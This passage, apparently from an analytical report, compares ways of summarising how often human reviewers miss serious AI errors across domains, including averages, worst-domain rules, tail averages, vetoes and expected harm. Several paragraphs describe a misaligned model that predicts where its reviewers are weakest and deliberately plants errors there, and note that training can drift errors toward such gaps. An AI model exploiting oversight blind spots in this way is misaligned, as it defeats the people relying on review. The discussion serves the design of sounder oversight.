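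Asking managers how much each domain matters raises a subtler problem because, as Reynolds notes, weights of this kind depend on the range over which the scores can vary. Suppose a manager judges that closing the whole protocol gap, from 80% to zero, would be worth twice as much as closing the whole letters gap, from 5% to zero. Each point of the protocol gap is then worth 2/80 and each point of the letters gap 1/5, so a point in letters should get eight times the weight. An analyst who heard "protocols matter twice as much" and entered weights of 2 and 1 would treat closing the protocol gap as 32 times as valuable as closing the letters gap.

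### The masking result

A weighted average can rank two systems in the opposite order to their results in the domain that matters most, no matter how carefully someone chooses the weights. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proves this for software that reads invoices and bank statements, where thousands of correctly read words can outweigh one dropped minus sign in the overall score.

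Suppose a system has scores $q_1, \dots, q_K$ in two or more domains, each between 0 and 1, with higher scores better. Its overall score is the weighted average $S = \sum_k w_k q_k$, where the weights are positive and add up to 1. For any domain $j$ chosen as critical, there are two systems, A and B, such that A has the better overall score but B has the better score in domain $j$.

The proof constructs them. Give A a score of 0 in the critical domain and 1 in every other, so that $S(A) = 1 - w_j$. This is above zero, because the other domains have some of the weight. Give B the same score $b$ in every domain, with $b$ somewhere between 0 and $1 - w_j$. Then

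$$S(B) = b < 1 - w_j = S(A), \qquad \text{but} \qquad q_j(A) = 0 < b = q_j(B).$$

For oversight gaps, each score becomes a miss rate, $m_k = 1 - q_k$. Overseer A misses everything in the critical domain and nothing elsewhere, for an average miss rate of $w_j$. Overseer B misses the same share $m$ in every domain, with $m$ larger than $w_j$. Protocols have a use weight of 1%, so an overseer who missed every serious protocol error and caught every one in other domains would average 1%. An overseer who missed 2% in every domain would average 2% and look twice as bad.

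The proof shows only that such pairs exist, and this one is extreme, but milder pairs are easy to find. Suppose the organisation in the invented profile could replace its review team with one that misses 20% of protocol errors instead of 80%, but 7% of errors in letters instead of 5%. The use-weighted average would rise from 9.75% to 10.15%, so a board relying on it would keep the present team. The equal-weight average would fall from 28% to 16.4%, so a board relying on that would switch. Equal weights give the sensible answer here, but the theorem applies to them too, so they would give the wrong answer for some other pair of teams.

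An average does put some limit on each domain, but usually a useless one. No miss rate is negative, so with $M$ as the average, $w_j m_j$ can't exceed $M$, and therefore

$$m_j \le \frac{M}{w_j}.$$

For protocols, the use-weighted average gives an upper limit of 975% on the share of errors reviewers miss, and the equal-weight average gives 140%. Both limits are above 100%, so neither rules anything out. To guarantee from the average alone that reviewers miss no more than 10% of protocol errors, the organisation would need a use-weighted average of at most 0.1% or an equal-weight average of at most 2%. Testing the reviewers on protocols directly would be far easier than getting either average that low.

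Lonkar accepts composite scores for ranking systems that have already met a separate limit in each critical domain, but they can't show that a system meets those limits. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) follows this order when evaluating AI advice to the operators of industrial plants. Advice that fails any hard check, for instance because it exceeds the system's authority, gets no overall score and is left out of the ranking. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) uses a looser design, scoring AI agents by a weighted average that is capped at the lowest score on any critical check.

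A calculation by Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, supports the distinction between ranking systems and accepting them. They grade audits of AI agents from 0 to 3 on three properties: who controls the auditor, how much technology the auditor shares with the system under audit, and how hard the evidence is to tamper with. For each of the 64 combinations of grades, they calculated how likely the audit is to expose the type of fault it is worst at exposing. They then checked how well the mean grade and the lowest grade each predict that likelihood.

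The mean and the lowest grade were almost equally good as rankings, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69. But with everything rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the mean overstated how much protection an audit offers in 92.2% of combinations, compared with 26.6% for the lowest grade. These figures follow from parameters that Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed. If self-review has some value, the mean ranks better than the lowest grade. The mean still overstated protection under most of the changes they tried.

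Human ratings suggest that choosing between the average and the weakest domain can also affect rankings. In an interim sample for *Evaluating Artificial Wisdom (AW)* (2026), raters, mostly physicians, scored AI systems' clinical advice. Rankings by average score and by weakest domain had a correlation of 0.771, so they would agree on most pairs of systems and disagree on some.

### A dial between the average and the extreme

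There are also summaries that allow some offsetting but make it more expensive as a gap grows. The simplest family is the *power mean*:

$$M_p = \left(\sum_k w_k\, m_k^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

An exponent of $p = 1$ gives the ordinary average. Raising the miss rates to a higher power before averaging gives the large ones more influence, and as $p$ grows without limit, the result approaches the largest miss rate in the profile. da Silva Vieira and colleagues compare the exponent to a dial that runs from full compensation to none. This is what the dial does to the invented profile:

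| Exponent | Equal weights | Use weights |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 28% | 9.75% |
| 2 | 39.1% | 13.3% |
| 4 | 53.8% | 25.9% |
| 10 | 68.1% | 50.5% |
| Limit | 80% | 80% |

The rate of exchange between two domains explains the pattern. For small changes, one point of miss rate in domain $j$ has the same effect on the power mean as

$$\frac{w_j}{w_k}\left(\frac{m_j}{m_k}\right)^{p-1}$$

points in domain $k$. With equal weights and an exponent of 1, a point in protocols trades for one point in letters. With an exponent of 2 it trades for 16 points, because the protocol gap is 16 times as large, and with an exponent of 4 it trades for 4,096.

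Weighting by use divides all of these by 50. With an exponent of 2, a point in protocols then counts only about a third as much as a point in letters, so an analyst who squared the miss rates to protect the critical domain would still favour letters. Weights and exponents have to be chosen together. In a made-up dataset of ten countries, da Silva Vieira and colleagues found that changing the weights moved the rankings about as much as changing the formula.

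Power means have two drawbacks. First, an average of 28% is the miss rate to expect in a random domain, but a power mean of 39.1% has no such direct interpretation, so explaining it to a board member would require describing how it was calculated, including the square root. Second, experiments can't determine the correct exponent, because it expresses a judgment about how much worse one large gap is than several small ones.

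Masking also occurs at every finite exponent. At $p = 4$, an overseer who misses everything in one of five equally weighted domains and nothing in the others has a power mean of 66.9%, and so still scores better than one who misses 70% in every domain.

### The same dial on capability scores

The best-known use of power means on AI systems measures their capabilities rather than human oversight of them. In 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues scored models on ten cognitive abilities, such as mathematics and working memory, with 100% representing a well-educated adult. They measured progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the plain average, which was 27% for GPT-4 and 58% for GPT-5. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objected that this average lets excellent mathematics offset a lack of long-term memory, and recalculated the scores using power means with lower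 exponents.

Because high scores are good here, penalizing weak abilities requires lowering the exponent. Exponents below 1 give low scores more influence on the average. An exponent of 0 gives the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n scores. An exponent of −1 gives the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores more heavily.

GPT-5's score of 58% falls to 16% under the geometric mean and to 0% under the harmonic mean. Fourati proposes averaging the results over all exponents from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%. Much stronger models have since replaced both, so these 2025 figures are useful only for illustrating the method.

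The 16% also depends on an arbitrary choice. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, and a geometric mean is zero if any score in it is zero. To avoid this, Fourati replaced the zero with one millionth of full marks. Because there are ten abilities, a replacement value a thousand times larger (0.1%) would have roughly doubled the result, to about 32%. A geometric mean of catch rates has the same problem if reviewers catch none of the planted errors in a domain, which can easily happen when there are only a few.

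### A precedent from development policy

The United Nations' Human Development Index (HDI) combines life expectancy, education and income into one score for each country. The index was originally the arithmetic mean of the three components but switched to the geometric mean in 2010, as Anand (2018) recounts in *Recasting Human Development Measures*. According to VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, the purpose was to stop treating the three as perfect substitutes. Under the arithmetic mean, a country scoring 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 would tie with one scoring 0.7 on everything. Under the geometric mean, the first country gets 0.62 and the second still gets 0.7.

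Critics complained that the change made African countries look worse. *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, a post from New York University's Development Research Institute (NYU DRI), replied that people should judge a formula by its principles, not by whose score it lowers. A critic answered in NYU DRI's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), agreeing that perfect substitution had been a dubious assumption but calculating that the new mean, with all the data held constant, sharply lowered the scores of many countries in sub-Saharan Africa. Both sides wanted to limit offsetting but disagreed about the result, because a formula that limits offsetting also determines how much each weakness lowers the score. An organisation that changes its summary of oversight should expect the same argument from any department that looks worse as a result.

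Copying the HDI's formula requires care. The HDI measures achievements, so its geometric mean penalizes low scores, but a geometric mean of miss rates plays down the high ones. For the invented profile, it gives 17.8%, well below the plain average of 28%, so the protocol problem would seem smaller. Applied to the catch rates (95%, 90%, 85%, 70% and 20%), it gives 63.3%, compared with a plain average of 72%, so the lowest catch rate pulls the summary down as intended.

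### Where an average is the right summary

Under some conditions, an average is exactly what the decision calls for. Let $N_k$ be the number of outputs in a domain, $e_k$ the share of them with a serious error, and $m_k$ the miss rate. The number of errors that get through is $\sum_k N_k e_k m_k$. If serious errors fall at random across all outputs, so that every domain has the same error rate $e$, then with $N$ as the total number of outputs,

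$$\sum_k N_k\, e\, m_k = N e \sum_k \frac{N_k}{N}\, m_k,$$

and the sum on the right is the use-weighted average. If every missed error also does about the same harm, total harm is proportional to that average. A board that wanted to minimize total harm could then rank review teams by it and lose nothing.

The invented profile breaks both conditions, because letters have ten times the error rate of protocols and a missed protocol error does a thousand times the harm. But the conditions may hold well enough within a group of similar tasks, such as several kinds of routine letter. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues similarly recommend that wellbeing indices use plain averages among measures that are close substitutes and a stricter rule between groups that aren't. They also suggest ranking the candidates with several different exponents and using the simplest formula if the order barely changes.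 In their made-up dataset, 13 of 16 alternative methods produced rankings that correlated with the plain average's ranking at 0.88 or more, and the disagreements were mainly about the countries with the most lopsided profiles.

Averages are also less noisy than the figures that go into them. Suppose the organisation tests its reviewers on 20 planted errors in each of the five domains every year. The standard error of the protocol miss rate is then about 9 percentage points, and that of the equal-weight average is less than 4. A change of about 10 points in the average from one year to the next would stand out from sampling noise, while the protocol miss rate would have to change by about 25. If the organisation gives all its reviewers a new tool that helps a little in every domain, the average may be the only figure that shows the improvement.

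This makes averages good for tracking trends, as long as the domains move together. When they don't, the average can stay steady while individual domains change a lot. Reynolds describes tests in which researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions for AI models. Across 32 comparisons, the median change in the average score was 0.7 percentage points, but the typical change on a single question had a median of 6.8 points, because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. In the invented profile, the use-weighted average would stay at 9.75% if the miss rate for letters fell from 5% to 3.4% while the miss rate for drug dosing rose from 30% to 50%.

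## The worst domain as the measure

The *worst-domain rule* summarizes a profile by its largest gap:

$$G = \max_k m_k$$

For the invented profile, the worst-domain measure is the 80% miss rate for laboratory protocols. It requires no weights, and good results in other domains can't lower it.

*Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), from an industry consortium that builds benchmarks, graded 13 chat models on seven hazards, such as hate and violent crime. Each model's overall grade was the lowest of its seven, which reduced the risk of overstating its safety. *AILuminate* (2025) describes the next version, which pools the responses on all hazards into one overall grade and reports the separate hazard grades beside it. The overall grade is meant for people without technical training deciding whether to release or buy a system.

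The two methods can produce very different grades. Suppose a model answers unsafely on 10% of the prompts for one hazard and never on nine others of equal size, while the reference system that sets the grades answers unsafely on 1% of prompts for every hazard. The model's pooled rate is also 1%, so its overall grade is "Good". On the one bad hazard, its rate is ten times the reference, so its grade there is "Poor". A buyer who read only the overall grade would miss the problem.

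### Failures that nothing else makes good

One argument for the worst-domain rule is that some failures can't be offset, such as the untraceable citations that Reynolds treats as a red line. But an organisation could also refuse to offset failures by setting a separate limit for each domain, without comparing the domains. Taking the largest gap requires a common scale, because someone has to decide that missing 80% of protocol errors is worse than missing 30% of dosing errors.

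A second version of the argument concerns work in which everything has to go right. Fourati connects strict summaries with the limiting-factor principle, that a system can do no better than its weakest component allows. *Position* (2026), a paper on how long evaluation scores stay valid, argues similarly about cases where one quality matters only if another is already present. Fluency, for example, matters only if a text is factually right. In such cases, the paper argues, overall reliability can't exceed the lowest component.

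The five kinds of work in the invented profile are mostly not linked like this, since a flawed protocol does nothing to a letter. They could be linked within one project. Suppose a clinical trial used the model for its software, dosing and laboratory protocols, and each part contained one serious error. If catching one error had no bearing on catching another, reviewers would catch all three with probability

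$$0.90 \times 0.70 \times 0.20 = 12.6\%.$$

The lowest catch rate is 20%, so even the worst domain gives too favourable a picture of the whole project.

### Errors that seek out the gap

The other argument is that errors may not occur at random. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) examines how to divide a limited budget among sites that need protection. The best policy is to spend where the money has the most effect when the threat is chance events, and to spread the money to reduce the possible damage at the most vulnerable sites when an opponent chooses the target. Neither policy matches the common practice of dividing a budget proportionally.

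In the invented profile, the expected harm from placing one serious error in a domain is the miss rate times the harm per missed error. That is 800 harm units for laboratory protocols, 150 for drug dosing and at most 3 for any other domain. Someone trying to do the most harm with one error will therefore place it in laboratory protocols, however rarely the model makes such errors on its own.

Accidental errors lead to a different priority. Every 100,000 outputs contain eight serious dosing errors and one serious protocol error, so missed dosing errors do 1,200 units of harm and missed protocol errors do 800. Reducing the dosing miss rate by one percentage point would prevent 40 units, and the same reduction for protocols would prevent 10. If a one-point reduction costs the same in either domain, an organisation that faces only accidents should begin with dosing.

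An organisation that faces a deliberate opponent should first improve oversight of protocols until the miss rate there falls from 80% to 15%. At that point, one error does 150 units of expected harm in either domain. Further protection requires improving both domains together, because the opponent will target the weaker one.

Very few deliberate errors are enough to change the priority. One deliberate error in every 200,000 outputs, if placed in a protocol, would add 400 units of harm per 100,000 outputs and bring protocols level with dosing. Such errors would make up less than 0.1% of all serious errors in the profile. Reducing accidental harm in dosing would still take fewer resources per point. The worst domain can therefore deserve special attention even if an organisation doesn't believe that most errors are deliberate.

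This calculation also shows that the argument supports a slightly different rule, because an opponent looks for the domain where miss rate times harm is largest. Here that domain also has the highest miss rate, but it needn't. An opponent is also limited to the domains they can access. For example, a customer who can plant misleading text only in correspondence can't easily put an error into a laboratory protocol. Finally, miss rates measured on accidental errors may be too low for deliberate ones, which are designed to pass review.

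A misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, would have access to every domain in which people use it. To exploit the gap, it would also have to predict where its reviewers are weak and make serious errors deliberately. If it could do both, the organisation should plan for 800 units per error.

Training can shift errors towards oversight gaps even if nobody intends it. If developers train a model on reviewers' verdicts, they correct the errors that reviewers catch, but leave or even reward the ones that reviewers miss. Suppose this training removed every kind of error that reviewers now catch and affected nothing else. Serious errors in letters would fall by 95%, but those in protocols by only 20%. The protocols' share of all serious errors would rise from about 0.14% to 1.5%, so most errors would still be in letters. Such training makes poorly overseen domains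 more important, but it does not justify a summary that looks at only one of them.

In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of test condition can matter. They gave 18 AI models 1,188 test items on risks such as cyberattacks and manipulation. They varied how each item was presented, including by rewording it, changing its formality, and placing it in a simulated workplace scenario. They then compared each model's average safety score with a worst-case score, which averages only the least safe response to each item.

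The worst-case scores were about 15 to 37 points lower than the averages. Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.7 Flash all averaged about 72 out of 100, but their worst-case scores were 36, 50 and 49. Someone who can try several wordings would get a lot more harmful help from Llama 3.1 8B than its average suggests. The scores measure how models behave, not how well people oversee them. The worst-case scores also still average over risks, so a model could do very badly on one risk and have a respectable worst-case score.

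### Sixty-four hypothetical audits

Ghanem and Al-Bander argue for judging an audit by its lowest grade partly because someone who wants an undeserved clean report needs only one weakness. An auditor the client controls will sign anything, and altered records can support any conclusion.

Besides the mean and the lowest grade, they compared stricter rules, such as the product of the three grades. The table compares each rule with *worst-case assurance*, the chance that an audit exposes the type of fault it is worst at exposing. All values are again rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

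| Summary of the three grades | Rank correlation with worst-case assurance | Overstates it | Understates it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mean | 0.68 | 92.2% | 4.7% |
| Minimum | 0.69 | 26.6% | 23.4% |
| Product | 0.71 | 15.6% | 34.4% |

The minimum improves on the mean almost entirely by overstating protection less often, and the product overstated it even less often. This is partly arithmetic, because the product of numbers between 0 and 1 can't exceed the smallest of them. A rule that scored every audit zero unless it was perfect never overstated protection. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore accept that avoiding overstatement doesn't prove the minimum is the right summary. They keep the minimum because it understates protection least among the rules that rarely overstate it, and because it shows which property is weakest.

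The summaries can be wrong for individual audits. A regulator-appointed auditor with independent technology, but only the provider's own logs to read, has grades of 3, 3 and 1. In the model, this auditor finds most faults of two types but none of two others, which someone could have hidden by altering the logs. The true worst case is therefore zero, so the mean (0.78) and the minimum (0.33) are both too high. An audit graded 2 on everything has a worst-case assurance of 45.8%, so the minimum (0.67) is too high and the product (0.30) is too low.

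Ranking audits by their lowest grade can also put them in the wrong order. An internal team with grades of 1, 3 and 3 reaches 51.6% in the worst case, which is better than the audit with three grades of 2, even though the team's lowest grade is worse. In this model, strong technology and evidence partly compensate for a less independent auditor.

None of these figures comes from real audits, and they depend on stated assumptions, such as an internal team reporting 60% of the faults it catches. When Ghanem and Al-Bander let the extent of shared failures vary between types of fault, the minimum overstated protection in 31.1% of cases and the product in 28.5%, so most of the difference between those two disappeared. The mean still overstated it in 92.0%. The case against averaging is therefore much stronger than the case for choosing the minimum over other strict rules.

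### Stakes, hidden progress and boundaries

Under the worst-domain rule, a trivial domain can determine the result. If the organisation also used its model to suggest names for meeting rooms, and reviewers missed 90% of the serious errors there, the summary would rise to 90% and hide the protocol problem. The best solution is to apply the rule to miss rate times harm. If each missed naming error caused one unit of harm, meeting rooms would score 0.9, and protocols, at 800, would again be the worst domain.

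The MLCommons benchmark adjusted its scale in another way. Except for the top grade, a model's grade on each hazard depended on how its rate of unsafe responses compared with that of a reference model. The reference rate was 0.3% for indiscriminate weapons and 3.0% for sex-related crimes, so a model with a rate of 1.2% on both would get the worst grade for weapons and the second-best for sex-related crimes. This adjusts for what other models have achieved, which may not match how much harm an unsafe response does. If every model had a high rate of unsafe responses on the same dangerous task, the reference rate would also be high.

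Another objection is that the figure doesn't change when domains other than the worst one improve. If the organisation cut its dosing miss rate from 30% to 5%, it would prevent 1,000 harm units per 100,000 outputs, more than all the harm from missed protocol errors, but the summary would stay at 80%.

Under European water policy, a river or lake has good chemical status only if every regulated pollutant is within its limit. Just 38% of surface waters met that standard in 2021. According to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), widespread contamination by mercury and other persistent pollutants masks some positive trends. A country could clean up several other chemicals and see no change in its headline figure.

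A partial remedy is to compare the second-worst domains when the worst are tied, then the third-worst, and so on. Exact ties are rare with percentages but common with grades. In the MLCommons tests, five of the 13 models had the worst overall grade, but only three of them had it on all seven hazards. Comparing the remaining grades would have separated the other two from those three. This method wouldn't reflect the organisation's improved dosing review unless somebody treated its earlier and later protocol results as tied, so the organisation should also show the trend in each domain.

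The result also depends on how finely someone divides the work into domains. Splitting a domain can raise the largest miss rate but never lower it. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers missed 61% of silent defects overall but 92% in the task on class times. If every error were its own domain, a single missed error would give the worst domain a miss rate of 100%.

Merging domains does the opposite, so managers can improve their figures without improving oversight. If the organisation combined dosing and protocols into one "scientific work" domain, the reported worst-case miss rate would fall from 80% to about 36%, because dosing errors are eight times as common as protocol errors. Ghanem and Al-Bander's grades have a similar weakness, since splitting or merging the levels of one property can change an audit's lowest grade while the audit stays the same.

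The organisation can limit this problem by fixing the domain boundaries before it sees any results. It makes sense to group work into one domain when the same reviewers check it with the same methods and mistakes have similar consequences. By that standard, dosing and protocols belong in separate domains.

### Noise in the largest figure

On average, the largest of several measured miss rates is at least as high as the largest true rate, and usually higher. This is because bad luck in one domain can raise the maximum without being offset by good luck in another.

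Suppose reviewers miss 20% of serious errors in each of ten domains, and the organisation tests each with 50 planted errors. It should see 10 misses per domain on average, but the counts will vary. Let $F(k)$ be the probability of at most $k$ misses in one domain, from the binomial distribution. If the domains are independent, the probability that none has more than $k$ misses is $F(k)^{10}$. The mean of a count is the sum of its chances of exceeding 0, 1, 2 and so on, so the expected largest count is

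$$E[\max X] = \sum_{k=0}^{49}\left[1 - F(k)^{10}\right] \approx 14.5.$$

The first ten terms are almost exactly 1 each, and the others add about 4.5. Dividing the total by 50 gives an average worst observed miss rate of 29%, although the true rate is 20% everywhere. In 87% of such tests, at least one domain would show a miss rate of 26% or more. Planting four times as many errors, 200 per domain, would bring the average worst rate down to about 24%.

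The same effect probably explains some of the drop that Emmerson and colleagues found, because the lowest of several variable responses tends to fall below their average even if no wording is really harder for the model.

*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) studies a related problem in measuring whether AI models work equally well for different groups of people. Common summary measures tend to overstate the differences between groups, especially when some groups are small. Analysts sometimes respond by dropping the small groups, which leaves out people who may already be marginalized. Dropping small domains from the invented profile would remove laboratory protocols first.

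Confidence bounds are a better remedy. If the worst of the ten domains has 15 misses out of 50, an ordinary 95% interval runs from about 19% to 44%. That interval is valid for a domain chosen in advance, but not for one picked because it looked bad. A simple correction uses a 99.5% interval for each of the ten, so that the chance of any interval missing its true rate is about 5% at most. The interval for the worst domain then runs from about 16% to 50%, which shows how imprecise the observed rate of 30% is.

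When domains are nearly tied for worst, a few different errors in the test could change which one has the largest gap, so the usual uncertainty formulas for a smooth average don't work well for the maximum. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (2026), a paper on combining several measures of an AI system into one score, advises special care with minimum-type scores near ties for this or a very similar reason. Reporting intervals for all the nearly tied domains is safer than naming a single worst one.

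*Pooling* moves each measured rate towards the overall average, and moves the least reliable rates furthest. With $\bar{m}$ as the average across domains, a simple version is

$$\hat{m}_k = B_k\,\bar{m} + (1 - B_k)\,m_k, \qquad B_k = \frac{s_k^2}{s_k^2 + \tau^2},$$

where $s_k$ is the standard error in domain $k$ and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true rates. With 50 errors per domain and a true rate near 20%, $s_k$ is about 5.7 percentage points. If true rates typically differ by 10 points, pooling lowers an observed 30% to about 28%. If they don't differ at all, it lowers the figure to 20%, which is correct.

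Pooling is risky when one domain is unlike the rest. Suppose reviewers missed four out of five planted errors in a new domain. With the same average of 20% and the same 10-point spread, the pooled estimate would be only about 34%. That estimate could be right, but it could also hide a blind spot. An organisation should hesitate to pool domains that have different reviewers and different kinds of error.

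The simplest remedy is to retest the worst domain with new planted errors and report only the second result. Luck in the first test can't affect the new figure, which would average 20% in the ten-domain example. This takes 50 more errors instead of another 500. The retest gives a fair estimate for the domain that looked worst, but another domain could be worse and have had a lucky first test. When several domains are close, retesting them all is worthwhile.

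### Averaging over the tail

The *tail average* is a compromise between the worst domain and the average. It is the mean miss rate over a chosen fraction of outputs, starting with those that reviewers oversee worst. In the invented profile, the worst-overseen 5% consists of protocols, which are 1% of outputs, and dosing, which is 4%:

$$\frac{1 \times 80\% + 4 \times 30\%}{5} = 40\%$$

The method comes from finance. Banks used to summarize their trading risk mainly by *value at risk*, the loss they expect to exceed on only a small share of days, such as 5%. That figure stays the same no matter how large the losses on those days are. *Expected shortfall*, also called conditional value at risk, is the average loss on those worst days. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, replaced value at risk with expected shortfall in its 2016 rules on market risk.

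The difference also matters for oversight. In the invented profile, reviewers miss at least 30% of serious errors throughout the worst-overseen 5% of outputs. If the protocol miss rate rose from 80% to 100%, that statement would still be true, but the average miss rate across those outputs would rise from 40% to 44%.

Choosing a larger fraction makes the summary less strict:

| Worst-overseen share of outputs | Tail average |
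|---:|---:|
| 1% | 80% |
| 5% | 40% |
| 10% | 27.5% |
| 20% | 21.3% |
| 100% | 9.75% |

The fraction can be interpreted as a limit on how much an opponent can control where errors occur. Suppose a serious error is at first equally likely to be in any output, and an opponent can raise the probability for some outputs, but by no more than 20 times. The opponent does best by putting all the probability on the worst-overseen 5%, where reviewers will miss the error 40% of the time. An opponent with complete freedom would put the error in a protocol and succeed 80% of the time. The tail average therefore suits an organisation that thinks errors may become concentrated where oversight is weak but doubts that anyone can place them exactly.

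The tail average also avoids some of the worst-domain rule's problems. Cutting the dosing miss rate from 30% to 5% would lower the tail average from 40% to 28%, and legal summaries would replace dosing in the tail. Splitting protocols into halves with miss rates of 100% and 60% would raise the worst-domain figure to 100% but leave the tail average at 40%.

But the tail average, like the use-weighted average, depends on the workload. If the organisation doubled its letters, the worst-overseen 5% would include some legal summaries, and the tail average would fall to about 32% without any change in oversight. It also leaves out stakes unless the analyst applies it to harm instead of miss rates. Very small domains still barely affect it, since one that makes up 0.01% of outputs can move a 5% tail average by at most 0.2 points.

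*Position* describes a closely related family, the *ordered weighted averages*, in which the weights depend on a domain's rank instead of its name or volume. For example, averaging the two worst domains of the invented profile gives 55%. The paper measures how pessimistic each choice of weights is on a scale where the best domain alone is 0, a plain average is 0.5 and the worst domain alone is 1. The average of the two worst out of five scores 0.875. *Position* recommends the worst score as the default for safety-critical evaluation, and accepts a less pessimistic weighting for routine work if the analyst chooses it openly. It mainly objects to quoting a plain average as though that involved no choice of weights.

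### A veto for named domains

A *veto* applies the strictness of the worst-domain rule only to domains the organisation has named as critical. If the miss rate in any of them is above that domain's limit, the system fails, whatever its miss rates elsewhere. Otherwise, the organisation can use an average to compare the candidates, as Lonkar recommends.

*GAPS* (2025), a benchmark for AI systems that give clinical advice, gives each answer credit for the points it should contain and deducts credit for mistakes, but a single critical error reduces the score for that question to zero. This rule is reasonable for deciding whether a patient should receive the answer. It is less helpful to a developer who wants to know which model is closer to being safe, because an otherwise excellent answer with one critical error scores the same as an answer with nothing useful in it.

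*Evaluating Artificial Wisdom (AW)* includes a milder penalty, which reduces a system's overall score by the share of its ratings flagged for critical errors, so flags on 5% of ratings lower the score by 5%. A strict veto on single answers can be almost as mild if someone then averages the scores across questions. A system with critical errors in 5% of its answers and perfect marks on the rest would still average 95%. To keep good answers from offsetting critical errors, the veto has to apply to the decision itself, such as whether to use the model for dosing.

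A veto for critical domains keeps trivial ones from deciding the result, since nobody would name meeting rooms as critical. Once the critical domains pass, progress in other domains also counts. But near a limit, a little noise can change the decision. With 50 planted errors, reviewers whose true miss rate is 10% would miss more than 10% of them in roughly four tests out of ten.

The organisation should choose the critical domains as carefully as it sets the limits. If it named only protocols as critical and cut the miss rate there to 5%, one deliberate protocol error would cause 50 harm units on average instead of 800. An opponent would then turn to dosing, where one error still causes 150.

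## Weighting each gap by the harm it lets through

An average of miss rates counts a missed error in a letter the same as a missed error in a drug dose, unless an analyst adds the stakes afterwards. *Expected harm* includes the stakes from the start and follows a standard definition of risk. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes that ISO/IEC Guide 51, the root of many international product-safety standards, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The EU AI Act uses almost the same words. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) explain that the most straightforward way to combine probability and severity is to multiply them for each possible event and add up the results.

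For oversight, the event is a serious error that gets past the overseer. Take one output in domain $k$. It contains a serious error with probability $e_k$, and the overseer misses an error that is there with probability $m_k$, so the chance of a missed error is $e_k m_k$. If a missed error does $h_k$ units of harm on average, the expected harm from that output is $e_k m_k h_k$. Expected values add up even when the events are related, so for $N_k$ outputs in each domain the total is

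$$H = \sum_k N_k\, e_k\, m_k\, h_k.$$

For the 10,000 outputs of the invented profile, this gives:

| Domain | Errors missed | Harm units per missed error | Expected harm | Share of total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Letters | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 1% |
| Software changes | 1.5 | 10 | 15 | 6% |
| Legal summaries | 0.9 | 20 | 18 | 8% |
| Drug dosing | 0.24 | 500 | 120 | 51% |
| Laboratory protocols | 0.08 | 1,000 | 80 | 34% |
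| All | 5.22 | | 235.5 | 100% |

Laboratory protocols have by far the largest gap, but drug dosing contributes more harm because the model makes eight serious dosing errors for every serious protocol error. For a single output, however, the expected harm is higher for a protocol (0.8 units) than for a dosing order (0.3), so a manager should worry more about letting the model write one more protocol than one more dosing order.

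If nobody checked anything, the model's errors would do 820 units of harm. Oversight lets through 235.5 of them, or 28.7%. Expected harm is therefore the 820 units multiplied by an average of the miss rates, with each domain weighted by the harm its errors could do. As with any weighted average, a low miss rate in one domain can offset a high one in another, and Lonkar's masking result applies. Only the size of the offset differs. One percentage point of miss rate in dosing now offsets eight points in letters, compared with less than a tenth of a point in the use-weighted average.

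### Where the four factors come from

The number of outputs comes from usage logs and is usually the easiest of the four to get. For the others, an organisation has to combine weaker evidence. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop of 22 experts and sorted the evidence into experiments, records of past incidents, and expert judgment. They found no settled way to select and combine the three.

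Chan and colleagues propose retrospectives on real outputs, which can provide serious-error rates, although they expect difficulty with defining errors. Engineers mostly agree on what a bug is, but reasonable people disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific paper, and some defects emerge only long after publication. Legal summaries probably have the same problem.

There is also a shortcut. If reviewers catch $C$ errors in a domain where their miss rate is $m$, the number they missed is about

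$$C \times \frac{m}{1-m}.$$

Over a million outputs of all kinds, the reviewers in the invented profile would catch 56 serious dosing errors, which implies that they missed 24, and two serious protocol errors, which implies that they missed eight. Estimating missed errors from caught ones works tolerably for dosing but badly for protocols, because the number of missed errors implied by each catch rises steeply when the miss rate is high. If the 80% miss rate for protocol errors came from a test with 16 misses out of 20, the true rate could be from about 58% to 92%, and the same two catches could mean three missed errors or 23.

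Miss rates come from planted errors, and they need to reflect which errors reviewers miss. Suppose half of all serious dosing errors do 100 units of harm and half do 900, for an average of 500. If reviewers miss 10% of the milder errors and 50% of the worse ones, their overall miss rate is still 30%, but the expected harm is 184 units instead of 120. The formula therefore has to use the average harm of missed errors, not of all errors.

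Harm per missed error is the hardest factor to estimate. Jackson and colleagues report that estimates of damage vary widely between sources, and that incident records often omit what an AI system contributed. When records are insufficient, analysts turn to experts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) multiplies how often a dangerous sequence of events begins, how likely it is to run to the end, and how much harm results. Because data on harm from AI are scarce, its estimates come from a modified Delphi process, in which experts give estimates, see the group's answers and revise their own. Jackson and colleagues warn that this takes a lot of time, that experts are prone to bias, and that they struggle to give informed estimates without some initial data.

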